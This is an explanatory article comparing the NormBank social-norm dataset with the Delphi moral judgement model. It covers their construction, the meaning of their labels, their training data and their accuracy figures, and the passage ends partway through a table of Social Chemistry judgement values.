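# NormBank and Delphi compared: how a norm dataset and a moral judgement model classify everyday behaviour

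## What are NormBank and Delphi?

NormBank is a dataset of social norms, and Delphi is a language model that predicts moral judgements. Both come from natural language processing, the part of computer science concerned with text, and deal with everyday conduct such as drinking coffee, skipping work or talking loudly in a library.

Each NormBank entry joins a behaviour to a setting (the kind of place, such as a cafe), a set of constraints (stated conditions, such as "the person's role is barista") and a norm label, which is *expected*, *okay* or *unexpected*. The same behaviour can have different labels depending on who does it and where. Drinking coffee is expected for a customer in a cafe, but unexpected for a barista at work there or a child in a classroom.

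Delphi takes text in ordinary English and returns a short phrase, the open-text judgement. For "helping a friend" it returns "it's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it returns "it's bad". It also gives each act a class label of positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative. Delphi has no separate fields for place or role, so the text has to include any context.

In *NORMBANK*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University and Meta AI presented the dataset as a resource for AI systems that assist people or work alongside them, such as chatbots, social robots and augmented-reality devices. In their view, a norm is a standing assumption that new information can revise, and that information has a structure. They thought earlier work had overlooked both points. Their taxonomy of constraints, SCENE, sorts the information into features of the environment,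 people's roles, their attributes (such as age or religion) and whatever else they are doing.

Delphi is the older of the two. In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) asked how far a machine could learn moral common sense from many examples, without being given written rules. Most of the team worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and one author, Regina Rini, is a philosopher. Their online demo drew more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The 2021 abstract describes Delphi as trained "to reason about descriptive ethical judgments", while the 2025 abstract more carefully describes its task as "to predict the moral judgements of US participants". The later phrase is the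 better definition because the training rewards prediction.

### A shared name, and a difference in kind

Jiang and colleagues named Delphi's training data the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they shortened to "Norm Bank" in 2021 and again in 2025. The short name is easy to confuse with NormBank, a dataset that Ziems and colleagues published two years after Delphi first appeared. Neither dataset derives from the other. The Commonsense Norm Bank combines 1.7 million judgements from earlier datasets, while the roughly 155,000 norms in NormBank come from annotators whom Ziems and colleagues recruited.

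NormBank is easily confused with the Commonsense Norm Bank. When Jiang and colleagues give Delphi's accuracy on "Norm Bank" as 92.8%, they mean the Commonsense Norm Bank, but a reader who knows the 2023 NormBank dataset could well take the figure to refer to that dataset. The Commonsense Norm Bank has eleven times as many judgements as NormBank, but this does not mean it has eleven times as many norms, because it includes many rewordings. The same rule of thumb may appear as a statement, as its negation ("it's wrong to" for "it's okay to") and with its action recast as a question.

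NormBank and Delphi are also different kinds of thing. NormBank is a collection of records. A program can look up coffee, cafe and barista and find a label, but if nobody annotated that combination, the search returns nothing. Delphi is a trained model that will produce an answer for almost any English text, whether or not its training data contained anything similar. In the project's code repository, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the data and the model separately. The data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, is available through a request form, and the trained model is available to people who write to the first author.

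To classify a new combination that isn't in NormBank, someone has to train a classifier on the dataset. A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, using examples whose class is known. Ziems and colleagues trained three classifiers, starting from the small language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The best, RoBERTa, has 125 million parameters. Delphi has 11 billion, nearly ninety times as many, and it writes phrases as well as choosing classes.

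NormBank can sensibly be compared with the Commonsense Norm Bank on who supplied the labels and how much context each item carries. The RoBERTa classifier can be compared with Delphi on inputs, outputs and accuracy. Comparing NormBank directly with Delphi, and concluding that NormBank "handles" the barista better, would be a mistake because NormBank is a dataset of labels and Delphi is a model that predicts them.

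### What the labels record, and what accuracy measures

In both projects the labels come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks over the internet. NormBank's were English speakers in the United States, who worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned a median of $30 an hour. They received a setting and a behaviour, and described circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Delphi's makers reused labels from the source datasets, whose crowdworkers Jiang and colleagues describe as mostly educated, white and American. The labels in both collections record crowdworkers' judgements rather than how often people do something, and no ethicist has certified them.

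Accuracy here only measures how often a model's output matches the label stored in the dataset. Researchers set part of the labelled data aside before training and test the finished model on it, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Ziems and colleagues used 80% of NormBank for training, 10% for adjusting the models and 10% for the final test, and made sure that no pairing of setting and behaviour appeared in more than one part. A classifier trained on coffee in cafes would therefore not be tested on that pairing, although it might be tested on coffee in another setting. RoBERTa's output matched the stored norm label 75.4% of the time.

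For Delphi, the nearest equivalent is its choice among the three class labels, which Jiang and colleagues found to match the stored label in 79.6% of test examples. The more familiar figure of 92.8% comes from asking crowdworkers whether a sample of open-text judgements was plausible, which is a more forgiving test than matching one label out of three. A high score on either test doesn't show that the model is right about morals. A model that matched the stored labels perfectly would also reproduce the annotators' errors and prejudices.

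### Two kinds of norm

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued for separating two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and it influences others by suggesting that the behaviour is sensible. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, and it influences others through the prospect of praise or blame. The two are easy to confuse because they tend to coincide, since people mostly do what others approve of.

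A littering experiment shows the difference between disapproving of a behaviour and believing that it is uncommon. In a hospital parking garage, the experimenters either cleaned the floor or scattered litter on it, put a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. When the floor was clean, 11% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 41% when it was littered. Among visitors who had just seen someone else throw a handbill down, the figures were 6% and 54%. Visitors presumably disapproved of littering about as much in both conditions, but the experimenters had changed the evidence about what other people do.

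Most of Delphi's output is injunctive, since "it's rude" expresses disapproval without indicating how common the behaviour is. NormBank is harder to classify because its definition of "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely. In the coffee example, a customer's coffee is expected because customers usually have one, though nobody would reproach a customer who ordered tea. The barista's coffee seems to be unexpected because an employer might object.

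The word "descriptive" can also cause confusion. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive as opposed to *prescriptive*, because they intend it to describe the moral judgements people make, not to tell anyone how to act. A description in this sense can still be about an injunctive norm. For example, "Most of these crowdworkers think it rude to talk loudly in a library" is a factual report of disapproval. Delphi is therefore a descriptive model of mainly injunctive norms.

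Ziems and colleagues call their norms descriptive, not prescriptive, and they chose the neutral vocabulary of expectation partly to avoid questions about what people ought to do. By contrast, Delphi's "You shouldn't" reads like an instruction, although it is only a prediction of how crowdworkers would answer. Moving from that prediction to a claim about what people really should do requires another argument, which Jiang and colleagues openly leave to others.

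### Judgements that more information can overturn

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Everyday reasoning about conduct doesn't have this property. Dancing is generally fine in casual company and expected of a professional dancer. It is out of place for an adult visiting a dying relative in hospital, although a small child might dance in the same hospital's waiting room. Such inferences are called defeasible, or non-monotonic, because they usually hold but may have to be withdrawn when more is known.

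The dancing example comes from Ziems and colleagues, who also give a more awkward one. It is typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A rule that treats each condition separately and adds up the results will get this wrong. The judgement depends on the combination, which is the main reason NormBank attaches constraints in sets (2.63 per norm on average) and includes contrasting sets for the same behaviour.

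Ziems and colleagues wrote that models of Delphi's type "lack the capacity for defeasible reasoning", which looks too strong as an unqualified claim. Delphi's default judgement on "Helping a friend", with no setting, roles or reasons given, is "it's good". Adding "spread fake news" reverses that judgement, as defeasible reasoning should allow. One could object that helping to spread fake news is a different act, not the same act in new circumstances, and perhaps it is. The border between an act and its circumstances is blurred in free text, and Delphi does not need to draw it, whereas NormBank's format makes annotators put the behaviour in one field and the conditions in others.

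Ziems and colleagues make a narrower, better-supported criticism that a model like Delphi tends to default to the most typical context when none is given. NormBank avoids this problem because every behaviour in it comes with a context, but users must therefore supply a context before they can look anything up.

The table sets out the main differences, with the Commonsense Norm Bank in Delphi's column, where it belongs.

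| | NormBank | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Dataset | Trained language model |
| Input | None of its own; each entry lists a setting, a behaviour and constraints | A phrase, sentence or question in English |
| Output | A stored norm label: expected, okay or unexpected | For an act, a class label (positive, discretionary or negative) and an open-text judgement; for a moral statement, agreement or disagreement with a short phrase |
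| Size | 155,423 norms in 129 settings | 11 billion parameters; 1.7 million training judgements in the Commonsense Norm Bank |
| Source of labels | Crowdworkers in the United States, recruited for this dataset | Crowdworkers' judgements from earlier datasets, mostly American |
| Context required | A setting and at least one constraint | None; the user may add context in the wording |

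## How was NormBank built, and what do its labels mean?

To build NormBank, Ziems and colleagues first drew up a list of places and a vocabulary of conditions for workers to choose from. A language model then proposed behaviours, and paid workers decided when each one would be expected, okay or unexpected. The label "unexpected" covers nearly anything that would be out of character for a given person in a given place, including plenty of behaviour that isn't wrong.

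### Settings and the SCENE taxonomy

The settings come from two older collections. ConceptNet is a database of common words and phrases and the relations between them, and a search of it for kinds of place, location or area yielded 80 settings. MovieGraphs, a collection of social situations from film clips, supplied another 255 through its scene labels. The finished dataset has only 129 distinct settings. Ziems and colleagues don't explain how they got from 335 candidates to 129, though overlap between the lists and some pruning would account for it. The final list includes amusement parks, buses and elevators. It also includes a crime scene and the White House, which probably came from MovieGraphs.

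SCENE (Situational Constraints for social Expectations, Norms, and Etiquette) is the taxonomy that sorts the constraints. It borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) likened social life to theatre, where people play parts in front of an audience and try to keep the performance going. Ziems and colleagues added the notion of a script, from a 1977 book by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson. A script is what people know about how an occasion normally goes, and it determines which behaviour will seem in or out of character.

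SCENE turns these theatrical terms into menus. The environment menu has 404 constraints, including weather, lighting, noise level, day of the week, holiday and any of 195 countries. A group of restrictions such as "adults only", "formal" and "sacred" was added after feedback from the workers. Another 578 constraints describe a person's attributes, including age bracket, religion, diet, medical condition and loose adjectives like "dizzy" and "blonde". The remaining menus list roles and other things a person might be doing at the time. A worker can apply most of these to the person who performs the behaviour or to somebody else present, so a norm about smoking a cigar in a limousine can depend on whether the other passenger minds smoke.

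NormBank mostly borrows Goffman's vocabulary. Goffman studied how people manage the impression they make on others, but NormBank has no field for impressions and records whether an act fits the person's role. This is the most useful thing to know about the labels, because many entries make sense only as judgements of fit, not of whether the act is wrong.

Ziems and colleagues concede that some situations are hard to describe this way. The logic may be too hard for a worker to formulate, or the list of conditions too long to be practical, and some roles and behaviours have no short description. For example, one worker had to fit a complicated situation into the slots for a job, a condition and a behaviour. The worker labelled asking a taxi driver personal questions as expected of an undercover police officer who has caught the driver selling drugs to passengers and is trying to find out the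 driver's true identity.

### What GPT-3 contributed

Listing the roles for each of the 129 settings by hand would have been slow, so Ziems and colleagues used GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. They gave it the start of a list to complete, such as "Some roles at a casino:". They report an average of 5.5 roles per setting and 928 unique roles. These figures are inconsistent, because 129 settings with an average of 5.5 roles would give at most about 710 unique roles. One of the counts may come from a longer list of settings.

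GPT-3 also listed the behaviours. NormBank is partly meant to include conduct that people don't usually associate with a place, but a language model asked what people do in a library will mostly list reading and studying. The prompt therefore had two optional parts, which led to less obvious behaviours. Adding "never" prompted GPT-3 for things one would never do in the setting, and adding "if you were" with an attribute prompted it for things that a particular sort of person would or wouldn't do.

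The raw output averaged 776.5 behaviours per setting. Ziems and colleagues wrote filters to remove explanations ("because..."), mentions of the role or setting, and evaluative words such as "properly" and "should". The filters also removed negations such as "forget to" and "refuse to", leaving only the action. After a final round of manual filtering, 112.6 behaviours per setting remained, or about one in seven. Across the 129 settings, that makes roughly 14,500 pairings of a setting and a behaviour.

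GPT-3 did not determine the labels. Workers saw actions from its "never" lists in the same form as any others, and had to consider when each would be expected as well as when it would not. But GPT-3 did influence the range of subjects. Workers found the role they wanted on its menus 91% of the time, so its suggestions about who frequents a place appear throughout the data. Entries about attics, for example, involve air sealing specialists, insulation installers and pest control technicians.

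### Fixing the behaviour and asking for the context

For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues had workers start from a behaviour in a setting and supply the circumstances that would make it "expected", then "okay", and finally "unexpected". Builders of earlier norm datasets generally worked in the opposite direction, starting with a short narrative or situation and collecting the behaviour that people expected in it.

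The sample form in the paper uses a dentist's office and the behaviour "ask for a toothbrush". In one set of circumstances for "expected", the person asking is a child who is about to leave and the other person is a dental hygienist. In another set, somebody is brushing a person's teeth and a dental assistant is involved. The worker is given the label and writes short scenes to fit it.

The reversal is useful for training models. If "yell" appeared in a dataset only with bad labels, a model could score well by learning that the word predicts a bad label, without learning that yelling is acceptable on a roller coaster. In NormBank, a single behaviour can appear under all three labels, so a model has to use the conditions to predict the right one. Machine-learning researchers call groups of examples like these contrast sets, and Ziems and colleagues cite them as an inspiration.

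It also limits what the data can show about frequency. If a behaviour had ten "unexpected" entries and two "okay" ones, the counts would show only how many situations of each type the workers had thought up, not how often the behaviour is frowned upon. Those situations lean towards the unusual by design. The task form, which Ziems and colleagues reproduce, urged workers to look for creative constraints before ticking a box to declare a behaviour always or never expected. NormBank is therefore a better source on how circumstances change a judgement than on which circumstances are ordinary.

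### An OR of ANDs

Each constraint has four parts: a category, a name, a relation and a value. "The temperature is freezing" belongs to the category *environment* and has the name *temperature*, the relation *is* and the value *freezing*. The relation can also be *is not*, which lets a worker exclude people or conditions.

Constraints that have to hold together go into one table on the form, where AND joins them. If the behaviour has the same label in some quite different circumstances, the worker adds another table, and OR joins the tables. Logicians call a formula with this structure disjunctive normal form. Ziems and colleagues illustrate it with "spit at a dentist's office", which is unexpected if:

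(the person's role is dentist) OR (the person's role is patient AND the person is checking in)

With D for being a dentist, P for being a patient and C for checking in, the formula for the label "unexpected" is D ∨ (P ∧ C). A dentist who spits satisfies the formula because D alone is enough. A patient who spits at the reception desk while checking in satisfies it because P and C are both true. For a patient in the chair who spits after rinsing, P is true but D and C are false, so the label doesn't apply.

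The worker has to use separate tables to say when spitting is okay and when it is expected, so we can't infer that the patient's spitting is okay. A case that no table covers has no label. The worker can narrow a norm by adding constraints to a table, or make the label apply more widely by adding tables.

Each row of the released data holds a single AND set, so alternatives are in separate rows. For example, entering a church with a weapon appears once for a pastor and again for a worship leader, with the same label each time. To recover the full formula, a program has to gather the rows for a setting and behaviour and join them with OR.

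AND and OR are easy to confuse, so two of the six questions in the workers' qualifying test checked that workers could use them correctly. Both concern eating shrimp in a restaurant, and the worker is to assume that Judaism, Hinduism, veganism and vegetarianism all rule out shellfish. It would be wrong to say that eating shrimp is unexpected if the person is Jewish AND Hindu AND vegan AND vegetarian, because any one of these is enough and almost nobody is all four. The worker should put them in four tables joined by OR. AND is correct, however, for saying that eating shrimp is *okay* if the person is not Jewish AND not Hindu AND not vegan AND not vegetarian. This follows from De Morgan's law, a rule of logic by which "not (A or B)" is equivalent to "not A and not B".

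### Training, pay and size

The project put considerable effort into screening and training its workers. They needed at least 100 earlier tasks on Mechanical Turk and an acceptance rate of 98% or more. The instructions gave at least three worked examples for each norm label and explained 24 constraints. Workers who answered five of the six test questions correctly on the first try moved on to a trial round, in which the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each submission. There were 2,502 trial submissions, which implies roughly 190,000 to 500,000 words of feedback. Workers who produced three high-quality submissions could then start the full task.

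After that the checks were lighter. Software flagged workers whose answers hardly varied, and Ziems and colleagues audited three random samples of 250 annotations each. If an annotation corresponds to one norm, the audits covered about 0.5% of the final dataset. Labelling projects usually give the same item to several people and measure how often they agree, but that doesn't suit this task, because two workers who invent different situations for the same behaviour haven't disagreed. A norm in NormBank is therefore usually one worker's statement. When outside raters later looked at a sample, they judged only about half of it fully correct.

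Workers received a base rate and a bonus for every constraint they added. Ziems and colleagues wanted the bonus to encourage detailed and creative answers, and it presumably did, but workers could also earn it by padding. In one released row, going for a walk on a country road is okay for a person who isn't naked and doesn't have any of nine medical conditions, including appendicitis, malaria and Ebola. The worker could have written "is healthy" instead of listing the nine conditions, but would have earned less.

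The final dataset has 155,423 norms, which contain 408,407 constraints in total, an average of 2.63 per norm. The norms cover 70,215 situations, where a situation is a distinct set of constraints joined by AND. Each situation appears in about 2.2 norms on average, as one would expect when a simple condition like "the person's role is customer" can go with many behaviours. These figures follow the paper's text, because its summary table has the headings for norms, situations and constraints in the wrong order and so appears to list 408,407 norms. A footnote mentions 169,000 norms, perhaps from a count at another stage of the project.

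Attributes make up 36% of the constraints and roles 26%, with the environment and other behaviours at 16% each. Nearly 94% of constraints fit somewhere in SCENE, which is a good result for a taxonomy designed in advance. But workers found the exact value they needed on a menu only 69% of the time. They typed their own for the rest, most often when describing what else a person was doing (59% of those constraints). This is how menus with fewer than 2,000 roles, attributes and features of the environment led to the 63,000 unique constraints that Ziems and colleagues report in their abstract, many of which are one worker's wording for one occasion.

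### What the labels mean

Each definition has two halves joined by "or". The table quotes both halves and lists each label's name and number in the released data.

| Norm label | Duty | Probability | Released data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | "required by duty" | "anticipated with high probability" | expected, 2 |
| Okay | "permitted" | "anticipated with moderate probability" | normal, 1 |
| Unexpected | "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo" | "otherwise anticipated with very low probability" | taboo, 0 |

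The duty half of each definition is roughly injunctive and the probability half descriptive, so each label covers both kinds of norm. Both halves usually lead to the same label, and the word "otherwise" in the last definition implies that forbidden acts are improbable.

Speeding is an obvious exception. It is forbidden, which would make it unexpected, but it is also very common on many roads, which would make it expected. The definitions include no rule for which criterion takes priority. In the released data, a worker went by the prohibition and labelled exceeding the speed limit as unexpected for anyone who isn't an officer. Another worker could have gone by how common speeding is and labelled it as expected without misreading the definitions.

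The qualifying test for workers clarifies the labels a little. One correct answer is that carrying a gun can be expected on an airplane, presumably if the person is an air marshal. The label depends on the circumstances the worker supplies, which can be as rare as the worker likes. Another correct answer is that reading a book is not expected of an airplane passenger. Many passengers read, but they don't have to, and nobody is surprised when one doesn't, so "high probability" must mean much more than "common".

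This standard is hard to apply consistently. It implies that the cafe customer's coffee should be "okay", and some of the rows below suggest that workers didn't always follow it either.

The test also rules out labelling a behaviour both "expected" and "okay" under the same constraints. "Okay" in NormBank therefore means optional, which is narrower than in ordinary English, where anything one is obliged to do is also okay to do. The usual systems of deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, also treat whatever is obligatory as permitted. To find permitted behaviour in NormBank, a user has to accept both "okay" and "expected". For example, one row labels the president going into the presidential bedroom at the White House "expected", and a program that searched only for "okay" entries would miss it.

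### Eight rows of the released data

The following rows show how workers applied the definitions. The constraints are in plain English here, while the data files use a fixed notation.

| Setting | Behaviour | Constraints | Released label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government office | Accept gifts from lobbyists | The person is a civil servant; the country is the United Kingdom | taboo |
| Car | Exceed the posted speed limit | The person is not an officer | taboo |
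| Army base | Drink milk | The person is lactose intolerant; the milk is dairy milk | taboo |
| Auditorium | Sweep the floor | The person is a ticket taker | taboo |
| Arena | Eat with your hands | The person is not alive | taboo |
| Airplane | Talk to yourself | The person is a passenger; the person is praying | normal |
| Banquet hall | Have long hair | The person is a woman | expected |
| Gym | Ask someone for help | The person is child care staff and leaves the children unattended; the other person is front desk staff | expected |

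Most people would call the behaviour in the civil servant's row a taboo, or at least a prohibition. A civil servant who takes gifts from lobbyists abuses a position of trust, and other people are entitled to object. Speeding belongs in the same category, although drivers treat that rule more casually.

A lactose-intolerant soldier drinking milk is a different case. No one has forbidden it, and only the soldier is likely to suffer, so the worker has recorded practical advice. Someone who knows that milk will make them ill probably won't drink it, which explains the label more simply than the strained reading that people are expected to look after themselves.

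The ticket taker who sweeps the floor hasn't done anything unwise or immoral, and a manager might even be grateful. But sweeping is somebody else's job, so it would be a little surprising to see the ticket taker do it. SCENE's theatrical origins show most clearly here, since the ticket taker has only stepped out of character.

Another row describes a diner who isn't alive. The worker may have been joking, or looking for one more constraint to add. The row still fits the definition of "unexpected", because there is no chance that a dead person will eat with their hands, but a user learns nothing from it about arenas or table manners.

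All five labels are defensible if they mean "unexpected". The word "taboo" makes four of them sound like accusations. Three of those accusations are absurd, because the lactose-intolerant soldier, the helpful ticket taker and the corpse did nothing wrong.

The other labels are mixed in the same way. The child care worker's row is about duty, because someone who leaves children unattended ought to get help. The label for a woman's long hair at a banquet can only be about frequency, since no duty requires long hair. It also seems to fail the qualifying test, because many women have short hair, and a short-haired guest is no more remarkable than a passenger who isn't reading. "Okay" would have been more consistent. The airplane row is best understood as permission, since few passengers talk to themselves, but one who is praying isn't doing anything remarkable.

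### When "unexpected" becomes "taboo"

The two sets of names refer to the same labels. Ziems and colleagues used several entries from NormBank's training portion as examples in a prompt for GPT-3. One of them describes talking about sex in a cafe as "UNEXPECTED" for a barista, and the released data label the same entry "taboo". The praying passenger is "OKAY" in the prompt and "normal" in the data. The paper uses the vocabulary somewhat loosely, and at one point contrasts expected behaviour with behaviour that people consider taboo.

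Ziems and colleagues chose the neutral word "unexpected", but the released data uses "taboo", which is strongly negative. In their definition, being taboo is only one of several reasons a behaviour can count as unexpected. The "taboo" label in the data therefore also covers behaviours that are unexpected for other, milder reasons.

The name "normal" also changes the meaning, because it suggests that something happens regularly, whereas "okay" suggests that it is permitted. Someone who knows only the released names will therefore tend to read the bottom of the scale as disapproval and the middle as frequency. The definitions don't mix the two in this way, and doing so makes the praying passenger sound commonplace and the ticket taker sound disgraceful.

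How much this matters depends on the use. An ordinary classifier treats the three labels as arbitrary codes, so their names don't affect what it learns, but they can mislead someone interpreting its output. A home assistant that relied on NormBank and translated "taboo" as "you mustn't" would tell people not to drink milk. The risk is greater with a generative language model, because it has already learned from other text what sort of thing people call taboo. If it were trained or prompted with the released word, it could apply those associations to sweeping.

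The numbers 0, 1 and 2 can also be misread, though the risk is smaller. They run from forbidden to required, or from improbable to probable, but a higher number doesn't mean a better act. An expected act is not better than an okay one. Averaging the numbers can also mislead. If a behaviour is required of doctors and forbidden to patients, the average of 2 and 0 is 1, the code for "normal", although the behaviour isn't optional for either group.

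Anyone using the data can, and probably should, restore the original names with a simple substitution. But NormBank has no column for why a worker chose a label. The reason could be a law, a health risk, a job description or a physical impossibility, and the constraints only sometimes make it obvious. A user who wanted only the prohibitions would need people to re-sort the "taboo" rows.

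## How was Delphi built, and what do its judgements mean?

Jiang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, by rewriting crowdworkers' judgements from older datasets as questions with answers. The meaning of a Delphi answer such as "it's rude" therefore depends on what those workers did and how much of their work the rewriting preserved.

### Four sources of very unequal size

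About 87% of the Commonsense Norm Bank comes from one dataset, *Social Chemistry 101*. To build it, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from titles of Reddit posts, headlines of the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of very short stories. The Reddit posts came from a forum for confessions and another where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers read a situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Every rule had to pair a judgement with an action, as in "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", and make sense to someone who hadn't seen the situation.

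Delphi learned mainly from general statements such as rules of thumb, which aren't verdicts on the situations that prompted them. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules: injuring a person is unacceptable, people shouldn't steal, betraying a friend is bad, and wanting revenge is OK. Two of these concern the person who threw the punch and two concern the thief, but none of them settles whether this punch was justified.

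Workers then split each rule into its action ("running the blender at 5am") and its judgement ("it's rude"), and filled in further attributes, such as whether the action is legal. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Delphi*, the first version of their paper, that they used the action as the thing to judge and the situation as optional background. They used the worded judgement as the open-text judgement, and an attribute called social judgement as the class label. They also used whole rules as statements to agree or disagree with.

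Forbes and colleagues also had workers estimate how many people would agree with each judgement, from almost no one to over 90%. Delphi's developers left out this estimate, though it would have been useful. Without it, a rule that workers thought half the population would reject counts as much in Delphi's training as one they thought universal.

The other three sources label acts only as good or bad. ETHICS, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, contributes scenarios of one or two sentences in which a narrator describes doing something. The scenarios are meant to be uncontroversial and leave out dilemmas such as mercy killing. For Moral Stories, by Emelin and colleagues, a worker started from a Social Chemistry rule and wrote a situation, a character's intention and two actions that would fulfil it, one following the rule and one breaking it. Jiang and colleagues labelled the first kind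 of action good and the second bad. Social Bias Frames, by Sap and colleagues, contains social media posts annotated for whether they are offensive and what stereotypes they imply. Jiang and colleagues recast each post as the act of saying or posting it, which they labelled bad if the post was offensive or lewd and good otherwise.

These three datasets have no middle class between good and bad, so ordinary acts are labelled good. A narrator in the ETHICS portion who used some food with permission gets "It's good", where a Social Chemistry worker would more naturally have written "It's okay". Jiang and colleagues also derived the phrases in these datasets from the good or bad label rather than taking them from workers. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, they sampled the phrases from a list they had written by hand.

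### One rule of thumb becomes six training items

Most items in the Commonsense Norm Bank are free-form. In these items, the input describes an act, and the answer gives a class label and an open-text judgement. In yes/no items, the input is a moral claim, and the answer is agreement or disagreement plus a few words of text.

One Social Chemistry rule is that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. It was written for the situation "getting pissed with spontaneous change of plans". Jiang and colleagues print the four free-form items their templates made from this rule. The yes/no items in the table below are modelled on another of their examples, about turning down trips.

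| Type of item | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Change plans if there's a good reason | It's okay |
| Act as a question | Can I change plans if there's a good reason? | It's okay |
| Act with situation | Change plans if there's a good reason, when [situation] | It's okay |
| Question with situation | Is changing plans if there's a good reason good, given [situation]? | It's okay |
| Statement | It's okay to change plans if there's a good reason | Yes, it's okay |
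| Negated statement | It's wrong to change plans if there's a good reason | No, it's okay |

Forbes and colleagues had told their workers not to write pairs like the last two, because reversing a rule adds almost no information. But Jiang and colleagues generated the reversed statements semi-automatically, presumably because a model can't learn to disagree unless its training data includes statements it should disagree with. They also varied the grammar ("ate pizza", "eat pizza"), punctuation and capitals so that small differences in wording would affect the output less.

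The templates are crude. In the example, the angry person seems to be someone whose plans another person changed, but once a template joins the rule to the situation, the sentence reads as if the person changing the plans is also the angry one. Social Chemistry records which person a rule is meant for, but the templates don't use this information.

A more serious limitation is that the answer stays "It's okay" whether or not the item includes the situation. Items with a situation may help the model find the act in a longer sentence, but within each set they never show a circumstance changing the verdict. The same is true of Moral Stories, where the label stays fixed as the templates add the situation and then the intention. Good and bad items there differ in the action. NormBank's workers instead kept the behaviour fixed and varied the circumstances.

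Delphi's evidence that context matters must therefore come mostly from rules with a condition built into the action, such as "if there's a good reason". These rules seem to help. Jiang and colleagues trained one version on simple acts such as "speaking" and another on a mixture that included acts like "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was more accurate, even though the mixture was one-seventh the size.

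### From about 320,000 source items to 1.7 million

Jiang and colleagues publish counts that can be used to estimate how much of the Commonsense Norm Bank is repetition. If each source item appears once in every template, dividing the number of items from each source by the number of templates gives the number of source items. The division leaves no remainder in the training, validation and test portions, which suggests that the assumption is right.

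| Source | Items in the Commonsense Norm Bank | Forms | Implied source items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101, acts | 971,620 | 4 | 242,905 |
| Social Chemistry 101, statements | 477,514 | 2 | 238,757 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| Scruples, pairs of acts | 28,296 | 1 | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 2 | 14,121 |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 20,948 | 2 | 10,474 |

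Jiang and colleagues used a fifth dataset, Scruples, only for comparing pairs of acts. The two Social Chemistry rows draw on largely the same rules, so a total should include only one of them. That gives about 320,000 source items, roughly a fifth of the 1,670,620 in the finished collection.

On this estimate, the Commonsense Norm Bank is about twice the size of NormBank, not eleven times. Even that comparison is rough, because a NormBank entry took a worker much more effort than labelling a sentence. The rewordings are still useful because they prepare the model for the different ways people phrase a question, which is more a problem of language than of morals.

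### Training in three stages

Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model that takes text as input and produces text as output. Nicholas Lourie and three of Delphi's makers trained T5-11B further on six sets of questions about everyday common sense and called the result UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank to make Delphi.

Jiang and colleagues chose UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on facts about how the world works. To judge whether it's all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, one has to know that this could electrocute the child. The argument is sensible, but skipping the extra training stage and training T5-11B directly on the Commonsense Norm Bank changed the scores on their automatic tests by no more than 0.3 of a percentage point. Perhaps T5-11B already had most of the relevant common sense, or the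 test items required little of it.

In the third stage, training adjusted the model's parameters to make the stored answer to each input from the Commonsense Norm Bank more probable. This ran for 400,000 updates of 16 items each, or between four and five passes through the 1.39 million training items. No answer in the data comes with an argument or a cited principle, so the model had no examples of justified judgements.

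A marker at the start of each input showed whether it contained one text or a pair of acts to compare. Free-form items (acts) and yes/no items (claims about acts) shared a marker, so the model had to distinguish them by their wording. Jiang and colleagues tried separate markers and got similar results.

### A number and a phrase

Delphi writes the class label as 1 (positive), 0 (discretionary) or −1 (negative). The phrases may attribute a quality to the act ("it's rude"), deal with permission ("you are not allowed to") or express an obligation ("you should"). The following outputs come from the first version of the paper.

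| Act | Class | Open-text judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driving your friend to the airport | 1 | It's good |
| Mowing the lawn | 0 | It's expected |
| Skipping work when you are sick | 0 | It's understandable |
| Helping a friend in need if you're uncomfortable with it | 0 | You don't have to |
| Drinking soy milk if I'm vegan | 0 | It's good |
| Mixing bleach with ammonia | −1 | It is dangerous |
| Mowing the lawn using a mower you steal from your neighbor | −1 | It's rude |
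| Wearing a pajama to a pajama party | −1 | It's expected |

The class number and the phrase usually agree, but they can conflict because the model generates both as text and no rule checks one against the other. Pyjamas at a pyjama party are classed as negative but described as "expected", which makes no sense. The soy milk example is a milder mismatch, since "It's good" would normally go with 1. A program that reads only the number could therefore reach a different verdict from a person who reads only the phrase.

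### Five values become three classes

Delphi's class labels are coarser than the ones Social Chemistry's workers chose. Forbes and colleagues offered five values for social judgement:

| Social Chemistry value | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Spiteful, malicious or insulting | Slashing tires |
| Bad | Frowned upon, rude, unkind | Littering |
| Expected / OK | Normal, generally expected by society | Showing up to work on time |
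| Good | Kind or considerate | Driving a friend to the airport |
| Very good | Generous, perhaps heroic | Buying groceries for a financially struggling neighbor |

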